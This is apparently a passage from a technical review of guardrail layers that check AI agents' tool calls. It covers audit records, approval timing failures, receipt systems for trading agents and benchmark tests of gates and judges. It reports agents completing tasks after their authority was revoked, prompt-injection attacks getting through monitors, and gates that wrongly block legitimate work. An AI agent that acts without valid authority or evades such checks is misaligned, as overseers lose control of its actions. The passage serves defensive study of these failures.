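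### What an auditor needs to find

An auditor who asks why a payment went through needs more than the word "allowed". He and Yu store each decision as

$$C_t = \langle i_t,\ J_t,\ E_t,\ a_t,\ H(c_t),\ H(C_{t-1}) \rangle,$$

where $i_t$ is the proposed action, $J_t$ the agent's stated reason, $E_t$ the verdict, $a_t$ the action that ran, and $c_t$ the facts that the layer consulted. $H$ is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. Because each record includes the hash of the one before, an auditor can detect a later edit. He and Yu used their records to reconstruct 7,500 executed actions, and every one matched.

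That worked because fixed code gives the same answer every time. A judge may not, so an auditor can't rely on asking it again. For a layer with both, a useful record would contain:

- the exact call, the user it served, and the version of the policy in force;
- the facts each gate read, and when it read them;
- every gate's verdict, including "could not check" and "not run";
- the judge's model version, prompt, score, threshold and reason;
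- the final decision, and the name of any person who approved it;
- what happened at the commit, and what the post-condition check found.

An operator can use a hash of the facts to prove that nobody has changed them, but must also keep the facts themselves to replay the decision. A chain of hashes doesn't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their system relied on each gate to report its own name, so a gate could put a false name in an otherwise tamper-evident record. They changed the software to record which gate it had called.

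In health care, the log can contain private information, so the operator should restrict access to it and keep message text only where an auditor would need it.

### One payment through every stage

Suppose the operator of the payments assistant adds a rule that the assistant may pay only what the user asks it to pay. The user writes, "Settle the supplier's March invoice, minus the pallets that never arrived." The invoice is for $4,000, including $600 for the missing pallets. The assistant proposes transferring $3,400 to the supplier, which has already received $6,500 that day.

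The fixed checks run first. The call is well formed, the user has not revoked access, and 6,500 plus 3,400 is 9,900, which is under the cap. The layer reserves the 3,400 and gives the payment an idempotency key.

The layer needs a judge to assess whether 3,400 dollars is the amount the user meant. The first request to the judge times out, so the layer records "could not check" and holds the payment. On the second attempt, the judge reads the user's message and the invoice and returns a score of 12. This is below the threshold of 35, so the payment moves on.

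The final check rereads the revocation bit and confirms that the recipient and amount match those the judge evaluated and that the reservation is still in place. The layer sends the transfer to the bank, but the connection drops before a reply arrives.

The post-condition check queries the account and finds no payment. The bank's records may lag, so the layer again records "could not check" instead of "failed". It keeps the reservation and sends nothing more. A minute later the account shows one payment of $3,400 to the supplier, and the layer closes the record.

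## Failures that arise between the stages

The final check on that last payment reread the revocation bit, and then the layer sent the transfer. If the user had revoked access between those two steps, the payment would have broken the revocation rule. Every gate would still have returned a correct verdict, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented the violation.

### When an approval no longer fits the action

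In a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, a program checks a fact and relies on it later, when it may have changed.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in a system where several coding sessions share files. One session asked to overwrite a file. While it waited for approval, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first request was approved, the software checked the user, file path, operation and permission. All four were still valid, so the old write replaced the newer version. Zhang and colleagues then tied each approval to a specific version of the file, which blocked all 160 conflicting writes in a controlled test. They saw the overwrite in only one live run, so its frequency is unknown.

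An approval can also fail to cover an action when nothing has changed since it was given. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws that three agent products have since fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after the thing approved had changed. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the product did. Some products displayed a command without all its arguments, and one ran a command on a different machine from the one approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are.

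Ordinary measures of success can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the forbidden change every time and still received full marks, because the benchmark compares only the final database.

A larger test examined whether agents notice such changes themselves. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and one of these lapsed partway through the task. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 unless stated otherwise, in which the model completed the task without valid authority.

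| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to answer some requests. A notice worked almost perfectly for the three strongest models. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs. But even a careful agent cannot detect a revocation that comes after its last check.

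### Checking and acting in one step

Moving the check closer to the commit shortens the gap between them but doesn't eliminate it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining two tools when the first checks something the second relies on, so that the agent doesn't spend time reasoning between them. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, software that reread the approval just before writing still let through every change whose approval disappeared after the reread. Services that checked the approval and made the change in one indivisible step refused all such changes.

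That is straightforward when one database holds both the approval and the record. But in the payments example, the revocation bit is in the operator's system and the money is at the bank. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, which is a single-use, short-lived permit for one exact action. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same step.

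The reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the user revokes access. With a ten-second limit, a revocation could take about ten seconds to take effect. But a very short limit can expire before a write finishes. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost no writes finished within 100 milliseconds, while nearly 99% finished within a second if they concerned different records. A bank would also have to accept such reservations, and an operator can't assume that it will.

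Even a perfectly timed check can combine facts that don't belong together. Suppose one manager approves an invoice, the supplier reissues it with a higher amount, and a second manager approves the new version but then withdraws. The first approval is still live, and the second one names the current invoice. A gate that asks separately whether some approval is live and whether some approval matches the invoice would get "yes" twice, though nobody now approves the higher amount. With $J$ for an approval and $c$ for a condition, the gate needs

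$$\exists J\ \forall c:\ J \text{ satisfies } c, \qquad\text{not}\qquad \forall c\ \exists J:\ J \text{ satisfies } c.$$

So far, this failure has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

Tying approvals tightly to the recorded state also blocks legitimate work. All five models sometimes sent two changes to the same ticket together, both approved for its current version. The first change created a new version, which invalidated the second change's approval, so the protected service rejected the second change every time. It also rejected writes when someone had edited an unrelated field.

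### Receipts for financial market agents

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, apply these ideas to agents that place trades, answer customers or change a firm's risk rules. Their system, SAGE-Fin, requires a receipt for every such act. A receipt binds:

- its type, and the trusted service that issued it;
- the user, account or policy it applies to;
- hashes of the structured proposal and of the exact message or order;
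- the permitted scope, and a limit such as a maximum position size;
- a hash of the policy in force;
- an issue time and an expiry time;
- any conditions that must still hold when the agent uses it.

A receipt's type matters because an agent collects several receipts before a trade. One may show that the firm has reserved money for an order, but the trading system won't accept that receipt as permission to send the order. In the prototype, a proposed trade in Apple shares had a valid reservation but still failed the final authorization, partly because its evidence was stale.

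When the agent presents a receipt, SAGE-Fin works out the proposal again from the current conversation and account state. Let $x$ be the exact order, $c_t$ the new version of the proposal, and $\xi_t$ the current state. For a receipt $R$ with issue time $t_i$ and expiry time $t_e$, the check includes

$$t_i \le t \le t_e, \qquad H(x) = h_R^{x}, \qquad H(c_t) = h_R^{c}, \qquad \chi_R(\xi_t)\ \text{is true},$$

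where $h_R^{x}$ and $h_R^{c}$ are the stored hashes and $\chi_R$ stands for the receipt's conditions. The type, issuer, account, scope and policy must match too. The order must be within both the receipt's limit and the limit that applies now, and no required evidence may be missing or out of date.

If the agent changes an order from 100 shares to 1,000, the order's hash changes and no longer matches the receipt. Reworking the proposal catches a less obvious problem, where the situation changes but the text stays the same. Before SAGE-Fin, a customer of a digital-asset platform asked its customer-service agent how to reset identity verification. The agent answered from a written procedure that made resets unavailable in restricted jurisdictions. Still without a solution, the customer asked again later in the conversation and got essentially the same answer. Under SAGE-Fin's rules, the repeated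 question counts as a new type of proposal, so the old receipt would not cover the second reply.

A receipt can become invalid well before it expires. For example, a trading receipt may require a statistical model's estimate of the probability of a stressed market to stay below a threshold. If the estimate rises above that threshold, the trading system rejects the receipt. The agent can't fix the receipt by attaching newer evidence and has to apply for a new one.

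#### What the proof covers

Tang and colleagues prove that in any finite sequence of events, every act that took effect had a receipt that was valid at the time. The proof adds one event at a time. An empty sequence contains no acts, so the claim holds. If the next event is not an act (for example, a new proposal or a market update), it adds no effect. If it is an act, the gate must have accepted it, and the gate accepts only when every condition holds. The proof assumes that the clocks, the data feeds and the service that issues receipts are correct.

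A gate that refused everything would satisfy this theorem. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE-Fin doesn't guarantee that it will ever permit a proposal, and that missing evidence or market stress may leave no permitted action. An unauthorized trade violates the theorem as soon as it happens, but a wrongful delay can't be pinned to any one moment because permission could still arrive later, as with the missing confirmation in Ray's payment example.

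In financial markets, a delay can cost as much as a bad trade. When SAGE-Fin's prototype detects a stressed market, it cuts the permitted trade size to zero. The published formula makes no exception for a sale that would reduce a client's losses, so the client could be unable to sell falling shares even though every gate is working correctly. A firm would need a separate rule for such sales and a person to contact.

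Under the theorem, the agent can also use a valid receipt twice for the same order. Preventing that requires a ledger of spent receipts, which the prototype lacks. Santos-Grueiro's single-use reservations prevent such reuse, and an idempotency key would too where the exchange accepts one.

The tests of SAGE-Fin mainly show that the program follows its specification, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the expected answers for all 616 cases. In eight cases, a receipt was valid when issued but conditions then worsened. A version that checked only at issue accepted all eight, and the full version rejected them all. The part that checks replies to customers has run on a real platform, where an internal review was favourable but gave no public figures for errors or delays. The trading part is still a prototype.

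### How a block changes what the agent does next

A judge's error rates measure how often its verdicts are wrong on a fixed set of proposals. Once the guardrail layer starts blocking proposals, the agent reacts, and its later proposals may be safer or more dangerous than they would have been.

Ray uses two hypothetical systems to prove that a judge's accuracy alone can't predict the result. In both, an agent makes two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores are equally uninformative in each system. The first proposal violates the policy with probability $q$. If the layer allows it, the second is always compliant. If the layer blocks it, the second is compliant in system A but violates the policy with probability $p$ in system B.

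Suppose the operator will tolerate no violations. Since the judge can't tell good proposals from bad, the layer has to block every first proposal. In A it can then allow the second one, but in B it has to block that too. The expected numbers of compliant proposals blocked are

$$F_A = 1 - q, \qquad F_B = (1 - q) + (1 - p).$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$, these are 0.8 and 1.3. Yet the two systems produce identical logs when no gate is running, and their judges are equally accurate. An operator can tell which system they have only by running the agent with the gate on.

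Ray did this with a small open model as the agent and attacks from AgentDojo, running 949 episodes in each condition.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking nearly 80% of calls. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so blocking could not help. The smaller judge still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge had little downside, but its reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

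In the separate rerun of 389 attack scenarios, 5 attacks succeeded only when the smaller judge was running, and 22 succeeded only when the larger judge was running. The larger judge prevented 29 others. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge to feedback, but some are probably random variation, because successful attacks on the travel tasks in the main experiment rose from 8 to 9 even though the larger judge blocked nothing. The 22 cases are therefore not a reliable count of attacks that blocking caused.

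A gate can also use the agent's reaction to being blocked. Ray describes a small model in which a blocked agent makes a second proposal, and the judge gives all second proposals the same score. A second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high, compared with 2% if the first scored low. If at most 5% of runs may end in a violation, a gate that uses the earlier score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Ray chose the probabilities for illustration, so the size of the gain means little, but the result is a good reason to record blocked calls where later gates can read them.

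Feedback can help when the agent has a permitted alternative. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. Their instructions named a separately approved test site as the fallback. After the refusal, the three strongest models published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run.

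### Approvers who stop reading

Requests that a guardrail layer can't resolve often go to a person, and people who see many requests may stop examining them. Hospitals have the longest record of this problem. Their ordering systems warn doctors about allergies, interactions and doses, and doctors can usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

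Two later studies found rates near the top of that range. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than 4.4 million alerts from two Saudi hospitals. Prescribers overrode 95% of them and gave no reason for 37.7%. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) retrospectively reviewed 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients at another Saudi hospital and found an override rate of 92.2%. The most common reason given for an override was a promise to monitor the patient, and a post-condition check could verify that the monitoring took place.

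Many alerts should be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are tired or careless. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a retrospective study, checked 382 drug alerts against patients' records and found only 7.3% clinically relevant, though the drugs were chosen because doctors often override their alerts.

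Filtering out unimportant alerts helps, but clinicians still override some alerts they should heed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a cross-sectional study, covers US primary care practices that had filtered their interaction alerts this way. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as severe drops in blood pressure. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a 37% override rate for a narrower alert, which warned about common painkillers only when a patient's genes slowed their breakdown. The rate varied from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

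In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to separate two mechanisms that are both called "alert fatigue". A doctor may have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones, or may stop responding to an alert after seeing it many times. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that a doctor dismisses correct warnings too. An override rate alone isn't enough to tell whether doctors are overriding alerts because of either mechanism or because of sound judgment.

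Approving an agent's actions most resembles handling drug alerts in the mix of cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, about five in six of the cases the judge sent to a reviewer were compliant, so the reviewer learns to expect nothing wrong. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a doctor who gets an alert about a drug has just chosen it and usually knows the patient, while someone approving an agent's payment didn't choose it and may know little about it. The approver has less reason to defend the decision but is also less able to spot a mistake.

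Evidence from coding agents is more direct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve when requests are constant, and Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate has the same weakness as the hospital figures, since most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

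The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main problem, though the decline is consistent with it. The prompts may be hard to judge, or people may not expect danger from them. Users do refuse some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in automatic approval. A bank employee who approves ten payments a day might also do much better than the testers did.

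A reviewer who did no better than those testers would stop only two or three of the 19 violations among the 117 proposals that the judge blocked. About 17 of the original 20 violations would then go through, compared with 1 if the judge's blocks were final.

Making every block final can also cause harm. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions* cites a study by Strom and colleagues in which an alert meant to prevent a drug interaction delayed urgent treatment for some patients. An operator could make blocks final for a few actions that are dangerous and can wait, and send reviewers fewer of the rest. The timing of review requests also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.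 The request should also show the complete action, since even a careful reviewer can't object to an argument that the screen leaves out.

However good its checks and its reviewers, a gate can judge only the actions that pass through it.

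## How guardrail layers are tested

To test a guardrail layer, researchers need to know which actions it should have stopped, and a deployed service rarely keeps such a list. Most studies therefore use benchmarks, in which a simulated customer makes a request and the testers have worked out beforehand how the database should look at the end. Reddy and colleagues name five things that a benchmark must have before it can test a fixed gate:

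- structured tool calls, so that the gate can read the arguments;
- policy-permissive tools, which carry out a forbidden call without raising an error;
- rules that a program can decide from the call and the recorded state;
- scoring based on the final state, since a forbidden change may leave no other trace;
- tasks that actually lead agents to break the rules.

Reddy and colleagues looked for a second suitable benchmark, and the closest they found was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks. They tried five gates on it, but only one ever blocked anything, because the tasks gave the agent little reason to break a rule. A gate that never blocks a call can't show any benefit, even if it works well.

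The airline tasks in τ²-bench meet all five conditions. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses those tasks and their scoring, the score requires that the database end in exactly the state that the task's reference actions produce on a fresh copy, and that the agent tell the customer every required fact. Policy compliance is not scored separately, so an agent that changes a booking without asking the customer to confirm can still get full marks if the change was right. Rabinovich and colleagues, cited in Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), found that 8% to 17% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

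### Benchmarks that never state their rules

Few benchmarks include explicit rules. Hong and colleagues searched a preprint server for papers up to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents. They sorted the benchmarks by the information each gives the agent about acceptable behaviour.

| What the agent receives | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | All |
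|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| General goals only | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Checkable rules | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checkable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The 68 benchmarks in the top two rows (85%) state no verifiable requirement. In one, the agent must refuse to help forge a passport, but its instructions don't say that safety comes before obedience. In another, the instructions prohibit fulfilling "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". In a third, about customer records, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead counts as qualified in one task but answer an almost identical question in another. No single rule fits both tasks, so nobody could write a gate that passes both.

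Four of the five benchmarks with checkable rules are about customer service, and the fifth is about the in-car assistant. This helps explain why so many guardrail results come from the same airline tasks. The review shows what researchers have chosen to measure, which may differ from the rules companies write for their own agents.

Even when the rules are stated, the measured violation rate depends on how many of them the testers turn into code. The automatic translation in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* covered more of the medical policy than Hong and colleagues' 23 hand-written checks, and the translated rules consistently flagged a larger share of the runs. A low violation rate may therefore mean only that the testers checked few rules.

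### Four gates on fifty airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran a GPT-4o mini agent on the 50 airline tasks, five times each, with and without four gates. The gates reject:

- a cancellation that breaks the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown;
- a baggage change that miscounts the free allowance or removes bags;
- any change to the number of passengers;
- any change to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

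The two versions ran through the same code and differed only in the gates. Before scoring, the researchers removed blocked calls from the record, because the benchmark replays the agent's calls in a copy of the database that has no gates, where the blocked changes would have gone through.

Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 21 percentage points. Fifteen further runs per task with new random seeds gave a similar rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%. This replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky set of runs, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it can't show whether the gain would appear on other tasks.

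#### Silent failures

Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. The agent might cancel a non-refundable ticket, receive a normal reply from the booking system, and tell the customer that the cancellation went through. An operator reading the transcript would have no reason to retry or investigate.

Repeating a task shows how unreliable the agent was. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the benchmark estimates the chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed as

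$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, 3 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so $\text{pass}^2$ is 30%. Averaged over the tasks, $\text{pass}^5$ was 8.0% without the gates and 26.0% with them. An airline would care more about this figure than about the average success rate, because each customer gets only one attempt.

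#### Where the gain came from

At least one gate blocked a call on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighted by the share of tasks, the two parts give the overall gain:

$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 12.4.$$

The 5-point rise is almost certainly chance, because a gate that lets every call through can't have changed the result. That rise accounts for 6 of the 31 extra successes, so the gates' effect is probably nearer 10 points than 12. Few studies report separate results for cases where the gates let every call through, although doing so needs no new experiment.

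Reddy and colleagues also checked each block against the task's reference solution and counted it as wrong if that solution makes the blocked call. A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that were right. The audit covered the four gates and a candidate fifth gate about basic economy tickets. The last column shows the change in success after removing one gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision | Success after removal |
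|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Its verdicts were perfectly repeatable, so it consistently refused legitimate requests. An operator who looked only at the overall gain would have kept the gate.

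Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain because it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But success fell by only 2 points, and it rose by 4 points without the passenger gate, even though that gate had never made a wrong block. Differences this small could easily be noise. The cancellation gate's perfect record over 161 blocks is better evidence that it works.

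Precision is calculated only from the calls a gate blocked, so it doesn't measure the miss rate. It can also count a correct refusal as an error if the agent proposes the reference solution's steps in the wrong order, as with the flight change and cabin upgrade in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. That study used a simpler test for wrong blocks: it ran all 49 changes in the reference solutions through the gate in their proper order, and the gate blocked none of them. This test takes seconds and needs no agent, and it would probably have exposed the fault in the baggage gate before any experiment.

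#### Tasks where the gates should not help

Reddy and colleagues ran two negative controls, which are tests where adding the gates should make no difference. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already check many of their own preconditions, success fell from 40 of 64 runs without the gates to 37 with them, largely because a mistake in one gate blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. On 200 entries of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the gate never blocked anything and success barely changed (52.5% without it, 51.0% with it). If success had risen in either test, the cause would have been something other than blocking silent violations.

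The measured gain depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the gates. On eight airline tasks chosen because they contain many such violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12. A vendor who reported only the 30-point gain could mislead a buyer, even though the figure is accurate.

A correct block also doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. On one task, the agent kept repeating a blocked call and failed all five times. The gates did best on a task where a customer lied about a booking to get it cancelled. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, while no version without them solved it in more than 1 in 16. The gate checked the booking itself, so the lie didn't affect the result.

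With the gates, the stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates still blocked calls it proposed in 43 of 250 runs, so a better model had not made them redundant. But the confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, nobody has replicated the result, and the gates seem to have made results worse on three tasks.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and then tested them on existing tasks. A fairer test would freeze the gates and use new tasks. The agent also receives a reason with every block, and some of the gain may come from those reasons. Reddy and colleagues did not test blocks without reasons, but Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD both with and without feedback.

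### Scoring 2,160 episodes four ways

A company that runs an agent usually has no reference database to compare with. It may instead ask a model to read the transcript of a conversation and decide whether the agent did its job. Im tested whether such a judge agrees with the benchmark's own score. The study used 90 tasks from τ²-bench (50 airline, 40 retail), two agent models, four gate settings and three repetitions, which makes 2,160 episodes. Im scored every episode in four ways:

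- by the final state, as the benchmark does;
- with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, that read the conversation and the tool calls;
- with the same judge, given the policy as well;
- with a short program that compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with final-state scoring in only 56.2%. Both figures result from the judge passing 2,065 of the 2,160 episodes, or about 96%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that final-state scoring failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that final-state scoring passed. A program that passed every episode would have agreed with final-state scoring 53.4% of the time, nearly as often as the judge did, and would always have repeated its own verdicts. Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts is a common test of its quality, but here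 the test did not show whether the verdicts were correct.

To find out which method was correct, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing the scores. They confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protects, and 55 in which it did everything right. Im then gave the 120 episodes to stronger judges too, this time with complete transcripts.

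| Scoring method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Program that used the answer key | 0 | 2 |
| Final state | 0 | 9 |

With the shortened transcripts of the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had passed all 11 episodes. These conversations tend to end politely, so a reader who judges by tone would think the customer was satisfied. Giving GPT-4.1 mini the policy didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy caught every forbidden change but also marked 40 of the 55 correct episodes as failures. Some of those 40 may reflect a different standard, since the two people had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent corrected before the end, while a strict reader of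 the policy might count them as failures.

The two human annotators also found compliance hard to judge. They agreed on whether an episode complied with the policy in 65% of cases, and in 74% after meeting to settle their criteria. None of the four main scoring methods matched the annotators' final compliance labels better than a rule that marks every episode compliant.

These judges graded whole conversations. A judge in a guardrail layer has the easier job of reading one pending call, often with a checklist, so the figures don't apply directly. They still matter for testing, because a judge that passes nearly everything would make any layer look good. Sankar and colleagues, for example, had a model look for violations among the calls that LEANGUARD let through.

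#### The program with the answer key

The short program caught all 11 forbidden changes without any model calls, but it took one of its two facts from the benchmark's answer key, which records whether the agent should change anything in each task. This dependence, which Im acknowledges, weakens the result as evidence for simple checks over judges.

The perfect score also follows from how the 11 episodes were defined. An episode counted if the annotators judged the agent's decision to change the database wrong and the agent had made a change that the answer key did not call for. The program flags exactly the changes that the answer key does not call for, so it could not have missed one. A fairer measure is how many it caught of all 53 episodes in which the annotators found something wrong with the decision to make or withhold a change. The program caught 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the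 task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53 but raised more false alarms.

Im suggests that a company could create its own answer key by stating whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would work for a question about baggage fees, which should never change a booking. For a cancellation, the answer depends on the fare, the date, the insurance and whether the customer has flown, so the company would need the same rules to write the key as to write the cancellation gate.

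### Why the two studies differ on gates

Im also tested gates and found no statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. With the strictest setting, across both airline models, only the ungated agent made a forbidden change in 20 pairs of runs, and only the gated agent did in 13.

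This doesn't contradict the gain that Reddy and colleagues found, because the two studies used the word "gate" for very different things.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | Fixed code | A model, GPT-4.1 mini |
| What it reads | The call and the booking database | A shortened summary of the conversation, and the policy |
| What follows an objection | The call never runs | The call runs in two of three settings |
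| What the study counts | Tasks solved | Forbidden changes, and whether a change occurred when it should |

In Im's mildest setting, the software recorded the model's objection and ran the call anyway. In the middle setting, the agent could revise its call up to twice, and then the last version ran regardless. Only the strictest setting could block a call, and blocking ended just 15 episodes in the whole study.

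The summary was the other weakness. It covered the last 20 messages and kept the first 800 characters of each. If the result exceeded 6,000 characters, the summary covered only the last 8 messages. In one retail episode, a customer wanted to modify a pending order, which the policy allows. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the summary omitted it. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed the status, and then ended the episode. In another, the shorter summary left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

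Such cuts were much more common in retail, where 59.4% of tool results ran past 800 characters, than in airline tasks, where 27.5% did. This fits the results, as the clearest sign of harm was with GPT-4.1 on retail tasks. In 17 pairs of those runs, only the run without gates succeeded, and in 4, only the run with gates did, though this too could be chance. Im traced the fault in only two episodes and did not repeat the runs with a repaired summary, so nobody knows how much of the result the fault explains.

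In both studies, gates did nothing useful on retail tasks, where there was little to prevent. On airline tasks, a gate that reads the database and always blocks did better than one that reads a summary and usually doesn't block. The agents and measures also differed, so the comparison can't show which of the gate's features mattered most.

### Coverage and mutation tests

The wrong baggage rule and the truncated summary were faults in the gates themselves. Engineers can find such faults more efficiently by testing the rules directly than by running an agent hundreds of times. A rule-coverage test checks whether every rule decides at least one call in the test cases. In a mutation test, which is stricter, the engineer makes one small deliberate change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the test cases. If every verdict stays the same, the tests could not have caught that mistake.

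The daily cap of the payments assistant makes a good example. A transfer of 500 dollars and one of 20,000 would give full coverage, since the rule allows one and blocks the other. Both verdicts would be the same if the program forgot to add up earlier transfers. A better set of tests starts after the assistant has paid a supplier 6,500 dollars, and then makes three requests on the same day:

- A: 4,000 dollars to the supplier, which the cap should block;
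- B: 3,500 dollars to the supplier, which it should allow;
- C: 4,000 dollars to someone else, which it should allow.

| Deliberate mistake | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The program ignores earlier transfers | A, wrongly allowed |
| "At most 10,000" becomes "less than 10,000" | B, wrongly blocked |
| A blocked transfer still counts towards the total | B, wrongly blocked |
| One total covers all recipients | C, wrongly blocked |
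| The total never resets at midnight | None |

The last mutant survives, so the engineer should add a transfer on the next day.

*ToolGuardian* recommends both kinds of test but does not carry them out. It does include a coarser version of the mutation test, which removes whole groups of rules. With all its rules, the system gave the right verdict in all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several. Without the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out, it still got all 12 single actions right but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 combinations. A simpler version with further rules removed was right in 12 of the 20 scenarios. These drops show that the scenarios exercise the removed rules. The perfect score for the full set is weaker evidence, because the same researchers designed both the scenarios and the rules, and a danger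 they had not thought of would be missing from both.

#### What mutation tests have found

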